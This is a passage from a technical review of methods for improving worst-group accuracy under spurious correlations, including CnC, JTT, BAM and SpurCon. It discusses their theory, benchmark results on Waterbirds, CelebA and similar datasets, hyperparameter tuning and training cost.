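B has to exceed 1.05 when ρ = 0.95, as on Waterbirds, and about 3 when ρ = 0.55, as on CelebA. This condition resembles the one Fazla and Hashemi derived for the order in which a network learns features, and it has the same practical limitation, because nobody knows B for a new dataset.

Two papers from 2026 give further reasons for caution. *SAGE* clusters images with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The clusters matched the spurious attribute less well on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, possibly because cats and dogs look so different that the clusters partly reflect the animal instead of the background. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues argue that any single network's representations mix the spurious attribute with unrelated variation. They form candidate groups from several networks and keep the ones that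 prove useful in the network they want to correct.

### Alignment loss and Theorem 3.1

Zhang and colleagues justify comparing pairs with a measure adapted from Wang and Isola. The alignment loss of two groups g and g′ in the same class is the average distance between their representations, where f is the encoder:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(g, g') = \frac{1}{n_g\,n_{g'}} \sum_{i \in g}\,\sum_{j \in g'} \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert$$

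The alignment loss of a class y is the largest value across all pairs of its groups. In ERM models on Colored MNIST, alignment loss rose and worst-group accuracy fell as the correlation between digit and colour strengthened.

Theorem 3.1 connects the two. It assumes that the final layer's weight matrix has norm at most B (a different B from the one above), that the loss changes by at most C₁ per unit of change in the scores, and that the loss lies between 0 and C₂. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every class y satisfies

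$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}(y) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\le\; B\,C_1\,\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y) \;+\; \max_{g}\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|G_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

Here L_worst(y) is the expected loss on the worst group in the class, L_avg(y) is the class's average loss, and |G_y| is its number of groups. The proof has four steps:

1. Take one example from each of two groups in the class. They have the same label, so their losses differ by at most BC₁ times the distance between their representations.
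2. Average over all such pairs. The groups' mean training losses differ by at most BC₁ times their alignment loss.
3. Replace training losses with expected losses. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true average, gives an error of at most C₂√(2 log(|G_y|/δ)/n_g) for each group. The errors for two groups add up to no more than the square-root term in the theorem.
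4. The class's average loss is a weighted average of its groups' losses. If the worst group is at most a certain amount above every other group, it is at most that amount above the average.

The square-root term is largest for the smallest groups, which are the ones the method is meant to help. With δ = 0.05, it is 0.73 × C₂ for the 56 waterbirds on land, so the theorem allows a gap of nearly three quarters of the maximum loss even with perfect alignment. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, it is 0.15 × C₂.

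Step 3 is also weak because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network chosen independently of the examples, while training fits the network to those same examples. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained Waterbirds networks had very different results on training images and new ones. The theorem is therefore more useful as an explanation of why alignment should help than as a guarantee for a trained model.

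Even taken at face value, the theorem limits only a gap, not the worst group's loss, and the gap is small whenever the model does equally badly on every group in a class. A corollary limits the worst group's loss, but it multiplies the overall average loss by one over the share of the rarest class, a factor of 4.3 on Waterbirds. Computing the alignment loss also requires group labels, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

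An encoder that gives every image the same representation has an alignment loss of zero and no gap within any class, but its final layer cannot distinguish the classes. To test whether the negatives matter in practice, Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the alignment loss of the anchors and positives. On Waterbirds, this lowered the alignment loss from 0.60 to 0.22 but also made the model less accurate.

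The paper's table gives this version an average accuracy of 82.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. The two columns are probably switched for this version, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value that goes into it, and the CelebA row has the same problem. If so, direct alignment reached 82.3% on the worst group and 88.9% on average, compared with 88.5% and 90.9% for CnC. That would also fit the paper's statement that CnC did better on both.

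Zhang and colleagues estimated how much information the representations carry about the background, on a scale from 0 (none) to 0.69 (enough to identify it every time). The estimate was 0.33 with direct alignment and 0.002 with CnC. The representations also carried less information about the class with direct alignment, at 0.25 compared with 0.36. A low alignment loss is therefore not a reliable sign that a network ignores the background, because all the distances between representations may have shrunk together.

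A later theorem includes the missing part. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, express the worst group's error, in the usual case where the classifier relies on the spurious attribute, as

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}S - \tfrac{1}{2}K\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S combines the distance between groups of the same class with how strongly the classifier relies on that difference, and K does the same for groups of different classes that share a spurious attribute. If all groups coincide, S and K are both zero and the error is 50%. CnC's positive examples reduce S and its negative examples increase K, whereas direct alignment affects only S.

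### Results on the benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets, as reported by Zhang and colleagues.

| | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 (20.1) | 62.6 (97.3) | 47.7 (94.9) | 58.6 (92.1) |
| GEORGE | 76.4 (89.5) | 76.2 (95.7) | 54.9 (94.6) | – |
| JTT | 74.5 (90.2) | 83.8 (89.3) | 81.5 (88.1) | 69.3 (91.1) |
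| CnC | 77.4 (90.9) | 88.5 (90.9) | 88.8 (89.9) | 68.9 (81.7) |
| Group DRO | 78.5 (90.6) | 89.9 (92.0) | 88.9 (93.9) | 69.8 (89.0) |

On average, CnC's worst-group accuracy is 3.6 points above JTT's and 0.9 points below Group DRO's. Part of the lead over JTT depends on which JTT result is used. The table lists JTT at 83.8% on Waterbirds, but Liu and colleagues reported 86.7%, which would reduce CnC's lead there from 4.7 points to 1.8. CnC's Waterbirds score is also only three points above the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues reached with well-tuned ordinary training (ERM).

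The CelebA result is stronger. CnC's worst-group accuracy is more than seven points higher than JTT's, a difference of about 13 of the 180 blond men in the test set, and its average accuracy is also higher. In worst-group accuracy, CnC is nine points ahead of Idrissi and colleagues' ERM and three ahead of their best method that balances the true groups. GEORGE reached only 54.9%, so clustering alone doesn't explain CnC's score. On Colored MNIST, the scores of CnC and GEORGE are too close to show which is better, given their standard deviations of 3.0 and 2.3 points.

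On CivilComments-WILDS, CnC is clearly a worse choice than JTT. Their worst-group accuracy is the same, but CnC misclassifies 18.3% of all comments and JTT 8.9%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain CnC's higher error rate. One possible reason is that two clusters cannot represent eight overlapping identities, so many positives and negatives may differ in something other than the identity mentioned.

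CnC's worst-group accuracy improves when it uses the true spurious attributes instead of the first model's output, reaching 80.6% on Colored MNIST, 90.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA. JTT did worse on Waterbirds and CelebA with a perfect error set than with the one from its first model. CnC probably avoids this problem because its batches contain both classes equally, whatever their share of the training data. A more accurate guess at the spurious attribute should therefore help CnC, even on datasets where it would harm JTT.

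### Testing the sampling rule

Zhang and colleagues relaxed the rule in three ways to test whether it matters how pairs are selected. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, and the information about the background left in the Waterbirds representations.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Background information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnC | 88.5 (90.9) | 88.8 (89.9) | 0.002 |
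| Negatives: any example with the same prediction | 86.1 (93.6) | 75.0 (88.2) | 0.016 |
| Negatives: any example of another class | 82.2 (95.6) | 79.2 (89.5) | 0.160 |
| Positives and negatives by class only | 62.3 (96.8) | 61.5 (90.4) | 0.484 |

The last row is ordinary supervised contrastive learning. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy is no better than ERM's 62.6%, and its representations carry most of the information needed to identify the background.

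On Waterbirds, the positives seem to matter more than the negatives. When negatives are chosen only for having the same prediction as the anchor, many of them belong to the anchor's own class, so the loss pushes apart images that should be close. Even so, worst-group accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, and average accuracy rose. On CelebA, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 14 points, although the results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 5.9). Changing the rule also changes the mix of groups in the batch, so the table can't show how much of each difference comes from the comparisons.

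Aligning representations without regard to class also fails. Domain-adversarial training, an older technique, trains an encoder so that a second network can't predict which of two sets an example came from. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4% when Zhang and colleagues defined the sets by the first model's predictions, and 67.3% when they defined them by whether those predictions were correct.

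They also measured how CnC and JTT cope with mistakes in the first model's output. Starting from the true colours in Colored MNIST, they replaced each one at random with probability p and gave the result to both methods:

| Probability p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, worst-group accuracy | 78.4% | 70.2% | 53.8% | 43.6% |
| CnC, worst-group accuracy | 80.6% | 76.5% | 61.3% | 53.2% |

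CnC outperforms JTT at every p tested, but both methods lose a lot of accuracy, and at p = 0.25 the standard deviations are about seven points. Even a small p does harm because the dataset has only about 240 minority images. If the replacement colours are uniformly random, p = 0.01 marks about 380 majority images as exceptions along with the minority images. At p = 0.25 the number rises to about 9,550, so only 2% of the images marked as exceptions are real ones. The class labels stayed correct in this test, so it doesn't show how CnC would perform with the mislabelled examples that make JTT fail.

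### Contrastive training on frozen features

*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, by Zhang and Ré (2022), who also co-wrote CnC, applies the same idea without retraining the encoder. It starts from CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. CLIP stays fixed, and the method trains an adapter, a two-layer network that transforms CLIP's representations. The anchors are images that CLIP misclassifies, the positives are correctly classified images of the same class, and the negatives are the anchor's nearest neighbours from other classes.

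With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, this raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 83.7% on Waterbirds and from 74.0% to 90.0% on CelebA. An adapter trained with cross-entropy alone reached 60.8% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA. The adapter has about 1% as many trainable parameters as a full ResNet-50, so it may be possible to get much of CnC's benefit without training the encoder twice, if the fixed representations contain the information needed to recognise the class.

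### SpurCon: a version for medical images

Spurious attributes in medical images often come from treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube rather than the collapsed lung. Sohoni and colleagues describe a well-known chest X-ray model that was much worse at finding collapsed lungs in patients without a tube, who still need a diagnosis.

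*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) adapts contrastive training to such cases, replacing CnC's first model with a small amount of expert labelling. An expert picks ten images for each combination of class and spurious attribute, or 40 in total when both have two values. A fixed pretrained encoder, BiomedCLIP for medical images and CLIP for others, computes a representation of each image. SpurCon separately averages the representations of the picked images with the attribute and those without it, then assigns every other image to the group with the closer average.

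SpurCon uses every same-class image in the batch as a positive but gives the pairs different weights:

| Same class as the anchor and | Weight |
|---|---|
| Same patient, different spurious attribute | 4 |
| Same patient, same spurious attribute | 2 |
| Different patient | 1 |

Two X-rays of the same patient, one with a tube and one without, may differ in little else, so they isolate the effect of the tube better than X-rays of different people. SpurCon treats every image of another class as a negative, whatever its spurious attribute, and so drops half of CnC's sampling rule. SpurCon trains only a small network on top of the encoder, then fits a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the network's output.

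Nadir and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, on CheXpert chest X-rays with medical devices as the spurious attribute, and on ISIC 2020, a skin cancer dataset in which some photographs include a ruler. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.1 (89.0) | 35.6 (63.9) | 0.0 (98.2) |
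| Logistic regression, groups reweighted | 79.4 (88.6) | 71.0 (80.0) | 58.6 (74.8) |
| JTT | 84.5 (89.1) | 57.3 (71.1) | 51.0 (91.4) |
| Contrastive adapters | 77.7 (86.1) | 50.8 (67.2) | 24.6 (68.3) |
| SpurCon | 87.1 (94.5) | 73.0 (80.7) | 65.0 (80.3) |

SpurCon has the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, but most of the improvement on the medical images comes from the estimated spurious labels. Reweighting a logistic regression with those labels raises worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 35.6% to 71.0%, and the contrastive loss adds two more points. On ISIC 2020 the contrastive loss adds 6.4 points, but the smallest test group has 27 images, so if that is the worst group, the gain is fewer than two more images classified correctly.

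The comparison with earlier methods also favours SpurCon. On Waterbirds, SpurCon uses the bird's species in place of the patient, which gives it more detail than the class labels available to the other methods. JTT starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whereas SpurCon uses CLIP or BiomedCLIP. The contrastive adapters score 77.7% on Waterbirds in this comparison, but Zhang and Ré reported 83.7% and 86.9% with two versions of CLIP. Nadir and colleagues did not test CnC itself.

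Their experiment on artificial images is more informative about the loss. The classifier had to tell shapes with one hole from shapes with two, and the background pattern was the spurious attribute. Ordinary supervised contrastive learning reached 61.2% worst-group accuracy. SpurCon's loss with equal weights reached 60.3%, and giving extra weight only to pairs with different backgrounds raised this to 78.5%. The full weighting reached 80.7%. As in CnC's sampling ablation, nearly all the gain came from giving more weight to same-class pairs that differ in the spurious attribute.

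The method depends on how well the few expert labels generalise. The estimated attributes had an area under the ROC curve of 97.3% on CheXpert (100% is perfect and 50% is chance), but only 80.9% on ISIC 2020. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted a further 20% of the estimated labels on ISIC 2020, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 54.7%. That is below the 58.6% that the reweighted logistic regression reached, although the regression used the uncorrupted estimates.

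## Choosing when to stop and how strongly to regularise

JTT and CnC don't need group labels on the training data, but they have settings to tune, and poor settings can make them perform worse than ordinary training (ERM). JTT needs a stopping epoch for the first model, a learning rate, a weight decay, an upweighting factor and, on text, an optimiser for each model. CnC replaces the upweighting factor with a temperature, a weight for the contrastive loss, the numbers of positives and negatives in a batch, and the number of batches per update. Both methods also need a stopping epoch for the second model.

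### The published search grids

Liu and colleagues tried these values for JTT:

| Benchmark | First-model epochs | Learning rate and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40, 50, 60 | 0.001 and 0.0001; 0.0001 and 0.1; 0.00001 and 1 |
| CelebA | 1, 2 | 0.0001 and 0.0001; 0.0001 and 0.01; 0.00001 and 0.1 |
| MultiNLI | 1, 2 | 0.00002 and 0 (fixed) |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 1, 2 | 0.00001 and 0.01 (fixed) |

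On the text datasets, Just Train Twice tried upweighting factors of 4, 5 and 6, and either SGD or AdamW for each of the two models. With two candidate stopping epochs, that makes 24 combinations per dataset.

The search picked the longest first run available on every benchmark except CelebA, and the highest upweighting factor on both text datasets. Because these values are at the edge of the grid, a wider grid might contain better ones. The learning rates and weight decays for the image datasets came from Sagawa and colleagues, who had found them useful in experiments with group labels for all the training data, and a new dataset would have no such list to draw on.

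JTT's two models share a learning rate and a weight decay, so a penalty strong enough to under-fit the first model also restricts the second. CnC separates them. On Waterbirds its first model has a weight decay of 1 and its second 0.001. Zhang and colleagues searched these values for the second model:

| Benchmark | Learning rate | Weight decay | Chosen rate, decay and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
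| Colored MNIST | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.0001, 0.0005 | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.05 |
| Waterbirds | 0.0001, 0.001 | 0.0001, 0.001 | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.1 |
| CelebA | 0.00001, 0.0001 | 0.01, 0.1 | 0.00001, 0.1, 0.05 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 0.00001, 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1 |

Correct-n-Contrast tried temperatures of 0.05 and 0.1 and contrastive weights of 0.5 and 0.75 on every dataset. That gives 16 combinations for Waterbirds, before counting the number of batches per update. The paper did not search over the numbers of positives and negatives, but by default used as many as the sampling rule and memory allowed.

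### Why the settings are hard to choose

The learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs together determine how many examples the first model gets wrong, and the effect of the upweighting factor depends on that number. JTT's Waterbirds error set has about 257 images, so a factor of 100 makes them 85% of the entries in the second training set. If a longer first run left only 50 errors, the same factor would make them 51%. Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped network made roughly 660 errors, which would become 94% of the entries.

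Deriving the factor from the error set can loosen this dependence. Zhang and colleagues first tried factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 when they ran JTT on Colored MNIST. They got better results by repeating the errors within each predicted class until there were as many errors as correct predictions, which took about 1,100 copies of each error.

The first model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its errors are useful. On Waterbirds, JTT's first model has a training accuracy of about 94.6%, almost the same as the 95.0% of a model that uses only the background. Yet JTT's errors, which are a mix of minority and majority images, give much better results than the background-only model's errors, which are exactly the minority images.

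Liu and colleagues therefore judged each combination by the final model's worst-group accuracy on the validation set. A bad stopping epoch becomes apparent only after the second model has trained, so, as Qiu and colleagues point out, the compute needed for a search grows in proportion to the number of settings tried.

### The first model's stopping epoch

Liu and colleagues varied the length of JTT's first run on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. This narrow range applies only to one dataset and one training setup. At a higher learning rate, the first model would reach the same point in fewer epochs.

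Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, tried to make the stopping epoch matter less. Their method, BAM, gives every training example i its own adjustable vector b_i, with one number per class, and adds it to the network's scores during the first run:

$$\min_{\theta,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + c\,b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

The constant c controls how quickly the vectors change the scores. The gradient for b_i is c times the gradient for the scores, and b_i is multiplied by c again when it is added to the scores. Under plain gradient descent, each update to b_i therefore raises the correct class's score by an amount proportional to c²(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. For a landbird on land, p is soon close to 1 and the vector hardly changes. For a waterbird on land, p stays low, so the vector grows until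 it fits the label by itself, and the network then learns little from that image.

After the first run, BAM discards the vectors and collects the examples the network misclassifies. It upweights them as JTT does, but keeps training the same network instead of starting a new one. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds for long first runs.

| | 80 epochs | 100 epochs | 120 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
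| No vectors (c = 0) | 82.2 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| c = 20 | 84.7 | 81.8 | 77.2 |
| c = 50 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| c = 70 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.5 |

Training for 40 extra epochs lowered accuracy by 13 points without the vectors, but barely lowered it with c = 70. BAM adds c as an extra setting, but its exact value made little difference. Values from 0.5 to 100 all gave between 88.6% and 90.2% once Li and colleagues had chosen the other settings. The upweighting factor also made little difference once it was large enough. A factor of 20 gave 80.1%, while every factor from 70 to 180 gave between 88.4% and 90.1%. All of these tests used Waterbirds, so they don't establish that the same values would work on other datasets.

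### Tuning for average or worst-group accuracy

A team without group labels might choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the validation set. Liu and colleagues tested this for three methods that use no group labels in training. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in percent.

| | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
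|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

ERM scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, so all three methods do worse than ERM on both datasets when tuned for average accuracy. On Waterbirds, JTT goes from 14 points above ERM to 10 points below it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to JTT, because Liu and colleagues chose ERM's settings by worst-group accuracy as well, and an ERM model tuned for average accuracy might also have scored lower.

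Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker weight decay and more epochs. With those settings, the first model makes fewer informative errors, and the second can memorise the repeated images. JTT also lowers average accuracy somewhat in order to improve accuracy on the worst group, so choosing the model with the highest average tends to rule out the models that do best on that group.

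### CnC's criterion for the first model

Zhang and colleagues shorten the search by choosing CnC's first model before training the second. They keep the candidate with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which they take as a sign that the model relies on the spurious attribute.

The criterion has a weakness when one class is rare, because a model can also produce a large gap by ignoring that class. Four simple rules illustrate this, with averages weighted by the mix of groups in the training data:

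| Rule | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: go by the background | 95% | 0% | 95 points |
| Waterbirds: always answer "landbird" | 77% | 0% | 77 points |
| CelebA: go by gender | 55% | 0% | 55 points |
| CelebA: always answer "not blond" | 85% | 0% | 85 points |

On Waterbirds, the rule that uses the spurious attribute scores better on the criterion, as intended. On CelebA, the rule that ignores both gender and hair scores better. Real first models lie between these extremes, and CnC's use of clusters may recover information about gender that the predictions lack. But a large gap on an imbalanced dataset does not prove that the first model has learned the spurious attribute.

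The criterion also requires group labels on the validation set, and it is used only to choose the first model. Zhang and colleagues still compared final models to decide whether to use the first model's predictions or its clusters.

CnC's second run seems fairly insensitive to the contrastive weight. In the Colored MNIST test, worst-group accuracy varied by only about three points for weights from 0.4 to 0.9, a range that includes both values in the search grid. Qiu and colleagues identify the first model's weight decay as a more sensitive setting, which needs to be tuned as carefully as JTT's stopping epoch.

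### How many group labels are enough

JTT and CnC are meant for people who have no group labels, yet both rely on them for tuning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that validation labels are essential to JTT's results, but say that a small number is enough. They repeated the tuning with random subsets of the validation set, and JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of the images (119).

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* compares these results with those of two methods that train on the validation labels rather than using them only to choose settings. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) trains a network to predict the missing group labels. CROIS, introduced in the same paper, uses half of the labelled examples to refit an ERM network's final layer and the other half to choose settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent by the share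 of validation labels available.

| | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, JTT | 86.7 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 76.0 |
| Waterbirds, SSA | 89.0 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| Waterbirds, CROIS | 90.9 | 90.4 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| CelebA, JTT | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.2 |
| CelebA, SSA | 89.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, CROIS | 88.5 | 89.6 | 87.6 | 87.3 |

JTT's accuracy drops by more than ten points when the Waterbirds validation set is cut to a twentieth of its size, about 60 images. (The table's caption in the JTT paper attributes this drop to CelebA, but the figures are for Waterbirds.) On CelebA, accuracy does not drop even with 993 validation images. The identical scores in three of the four columns suggest that the search kept choosing the same settings, which is more likely when the grid is small and contains only sensible values.

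The 119 images come from the Waterbirds validation set, where half the birds of each type are on the "wrong" background, compared with 5% in the training set. If waterbirds are as common in the validation set as in the test set, the 119 images include about 13 waterbirds on land. With the training set's mix, a random sample would need about 1,100 images to include as many. Finding 13 such images in real data could therefore take nearly as much labelling as the full validation set.

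Even 13 images give only a rough measure of accuracy. Each image accounts for nearly eight points, and at a measured 87% the standard error is about nine points. The standard error rises to about 13 points with seven waterbirds on land, the likely number when only a twentieth of the labels are used. Random variation this large can easily make a bad setting look best, and it probably explains why JTT did slightly worse with 20% of the labels than with 10%. Qiu and colleagues add that datasets with more groups need more labels, because each group's accuracy must be estimated separately.

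SSA and CROIS do better than JTT in every column. Someone with group labels on a validation set can therefore get better results by training on some of them than by using them only to tune JTT. JTT has an advantage only when the labelled set is too small to train on but large enough to compare settings.

### Selection without group labels

Some criteria need only class labels, which every validation set has. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several of them in a benchmark of more than 10,000 trained models, covering 20 methods and 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they used each criterion to decide when to stop training and compared the result with the best stopping point according to the true groups. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each criterion lost.

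| Criterion on the validation set | CelebA | CivilComments | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Highest mean of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy did best on average, losing less than two points, while overall accuracy lost 15. It works less well on CelebA, probably because blond men are only 6% of blond people. ERM classifies 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men correctly, but its accuracy for the whole blond class is about 87%, which barely reflects the low accuracy on blond men.

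Li and colleagues proposed the class-difference criterion for BAM. For C classes, it is the average difference in accuracy over all pairs of classes:

$$\text{ClassDiff} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\text{Acc}(i) - \text{Acc}(j)\big|$$

If no two groups differ in accuracy by more than ε, then ClassDiff is at most ε, because a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies and so lies between the lowest and the highest of them.

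However, a model can do well on both ClassDiff and worst-class accuracy and still fail on the worst group. On data with the Waterbirds training mix, a model that uses only the background classifies 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds correctly. ClassDiff is practically zero and worst-class accuracy is 95%, but worst-group accuracy is zero. On the actual Waterbirds validation set, where half the birds of each type are on each background, the same model would have 50% accuracy on both classes. Worst-class accuracy would then reveal the problem, but ClassDiff would still be practically zero. How well these criteria work on Waterbirds may therefore depend on having a validation set balanced by background, which takes group labels to create.

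Two experiments on JTT lead to very different conclusions. Li and colleagues started from JTT's published code and chose models either by worst-group accuracy or by ClassDiff. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and chose by worst-class accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
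| Li and colleagues: JTT, chosen with group labels | 86.8 | 78.7 | 68.1 | 77.7 |
| Li and colleagues: JTT, chosen by ClassDiff | 87.1 | 75.4 | 66.5 | 77.7 |
| Yang and colleagues: JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 |
| Yang and colleagues: ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Yang and colleagues: class resampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 66.8 | 61.0 |

In the first experiment, JTT loses at most 3.3 points without group labels. BAM loses a similar amount on CelebA (83.5% to 80.1%) and almost nothing elsewhere. In the second experiment, JTT barely beats ERM on Waterbirds and does worse on the other three datasets.

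Different starting points probably explain much of the contrast. Li and colleagues kept the general settings of earlier work, including learning rates and regularisation that Liu and colleagues had chosen with group labels, so most of the options available to ClassDiff were good. Yang and colleagues searched much more widely, and 16 random draws may not include a combination that under-fits the first model by the right amount. The selection criterion seems to matter less, since selecting with group labels instead of class labels raised accuracy by less than two points on average across their methods.

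Someone with a new dataset and no group labels is in the same position as Yang and colleagues, and should expect results closer to theirs. Over all 12 datasets, JTT's mean worst-group accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 59.9% for ERM and 64.3% for class resampling, which draws equally from each class. JTT helped on some medical data. On CheXpert chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4%, but class resampling reached 74.3%.

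Yang and colleagues also warn against choosing models by worst-group accuracy alone. In their experiments, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, where precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct. A classifier for a rare disease can find more of the patients in its worst group by predicting the disease more often, but this also produces more false alarms.

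Newer methods still need tuning. The tree-shaped classifier that Garg and colleagues published in 2026 has an extra loss term that keeps later stages of training from undoing earlier ones. Removing the term lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points on Waterbirds, 17.6 on CelebA and 22 on a coloured version of MNIST. The best weight for the term differed between datasets and was not always the default.

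### Checks before the second run

Class labels are enough to spot three common faults in an error set before the second model is trained. For comparison, JTT's published error sets contained between 5% and 30% of the training data. An error set without these faults can still be poor, so the checks can only rule out bad settings.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The error set is empty or nearly empty | The first model has fitted its training data, exceptions included | Fewer epochs, a lower learning rate or stronger weight decay |
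| The error set is close to the whole training set, or to half of it with two balanced classes | The first model has learned almost nothing | More epochs, a higher learning rate or weaker weight decay |
| Nearly all the errors come from one class | The first model predicts the commoner class whatever the input | Longer training, or class balancing instead of JTT |

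## What training the whole network twice costs

Neither of the two runs in Just Train Twice takes the same compute as one run of ordinary training (ERM), so the total isn't necessarily double, despite the method's name. The first run stops early and takes little compute. The second trains on a dataset that is up to six times larger because it repeats the examples the first model misclassified, and this run accounts for nearly all of the compute on the image benchmarks.

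### A formula for JTT's cost

Training spends most of its compute on passing examples through the network and updating the weights, so the number of examples processed is a reasonable measure of cost. Suppose that ERM and JTT's second model both train for K epochs on a dataset of n examples. JTT's first model trains for T epochs and misclassifies a share e of the examples, and λ is the upweighting factor. Then:

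1. ERM processes Kn examples.
2. JTT's first model processes Tn examples.
3. The larger training set has λ copies of en examples and one copy of the other (1 − e)n, or n(1 + (λ − 1)e) entries in all. The second model processes them K times.

Dividing JTT's total by ERM's gives

$$\frac{\text{cost of JTT}}{\text{cost of ERM}} = \frac{T + K\big(1 + (\lambda - 1)\,e\big)}{K} = \frac{T}{K} + 1 + (\lambda - 1)\,e$$

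The error share e is the worst group's recall times its share of the training data, divided by its precision. Liu and colleagues published all three figures. On Waterbirds, e is 0.875 × 0.0117 / 0.191, or about 5.4%.

| | T | K | λ | Error share | First run (ERM = 1) | Second run (ERM = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 300 | 100 | 5.4% | 0.20 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 50 | 8.6% | 0.02 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
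| MultiNLI | 2 | 5 | 6 | 29% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 2 | 5 | 6 | 11% | 0.40 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

These estimates assume that ERM and the second model both train for the maximum number of epochs. They leave out the pass through the training data that collects the first model's predictions. That pass needs no weight updates and takes roughly a third of the compute of a training epoch, which is negligible in a run of 300 epochs but adds about 0.07 to the text totals.

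Despite its name, Just Train Twice takes twice as much training as ERM only on CivilComments-WILDS. On Waterbirds, the first run is 3% of the total, and the extra copies of about 257 images add as much training as five ERM runs. MultiNLI has a much larger error set, but its second run is shorter because the upweighting factor is only 6.

A higher factor can add a lot of compute for very little accuracy. Li and colleagues retuned JTT for their own comparison and got their best Waterbirds result with 60 first-model epochs and a factor of 140. If the error share is the same, this raises the training compute from 6.5 to about 8.7 ERM runs. Worst-group accuracy was 86.8%, compared with the 86.7% Liu and colleagues reported with a factor of 100.

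### Measured times for JTT

Qiu and colleagues timed JTT on a single Nvidia RTX 8000 GPU and found that it took about three times as long as ERM on average (an overhead of 205%). They say it took more than twice as long because strong regularisation makes the first model converge slowly and the repeated examples make each epoch of the second run longer.

The first reason applies more to tuning than to a single run with known settings. Qiu and colleagues argue that the first model must train to convergence before anyone can tell which epoch it should have stopped at. Once that epoch is known, the first model needs only 60 of the 300 epochs on Waterbirds and one of the 50 on CelebA. Even a full 300-epoch first run would raise the Waterbirds estimate only from 6.5 to 7.3.

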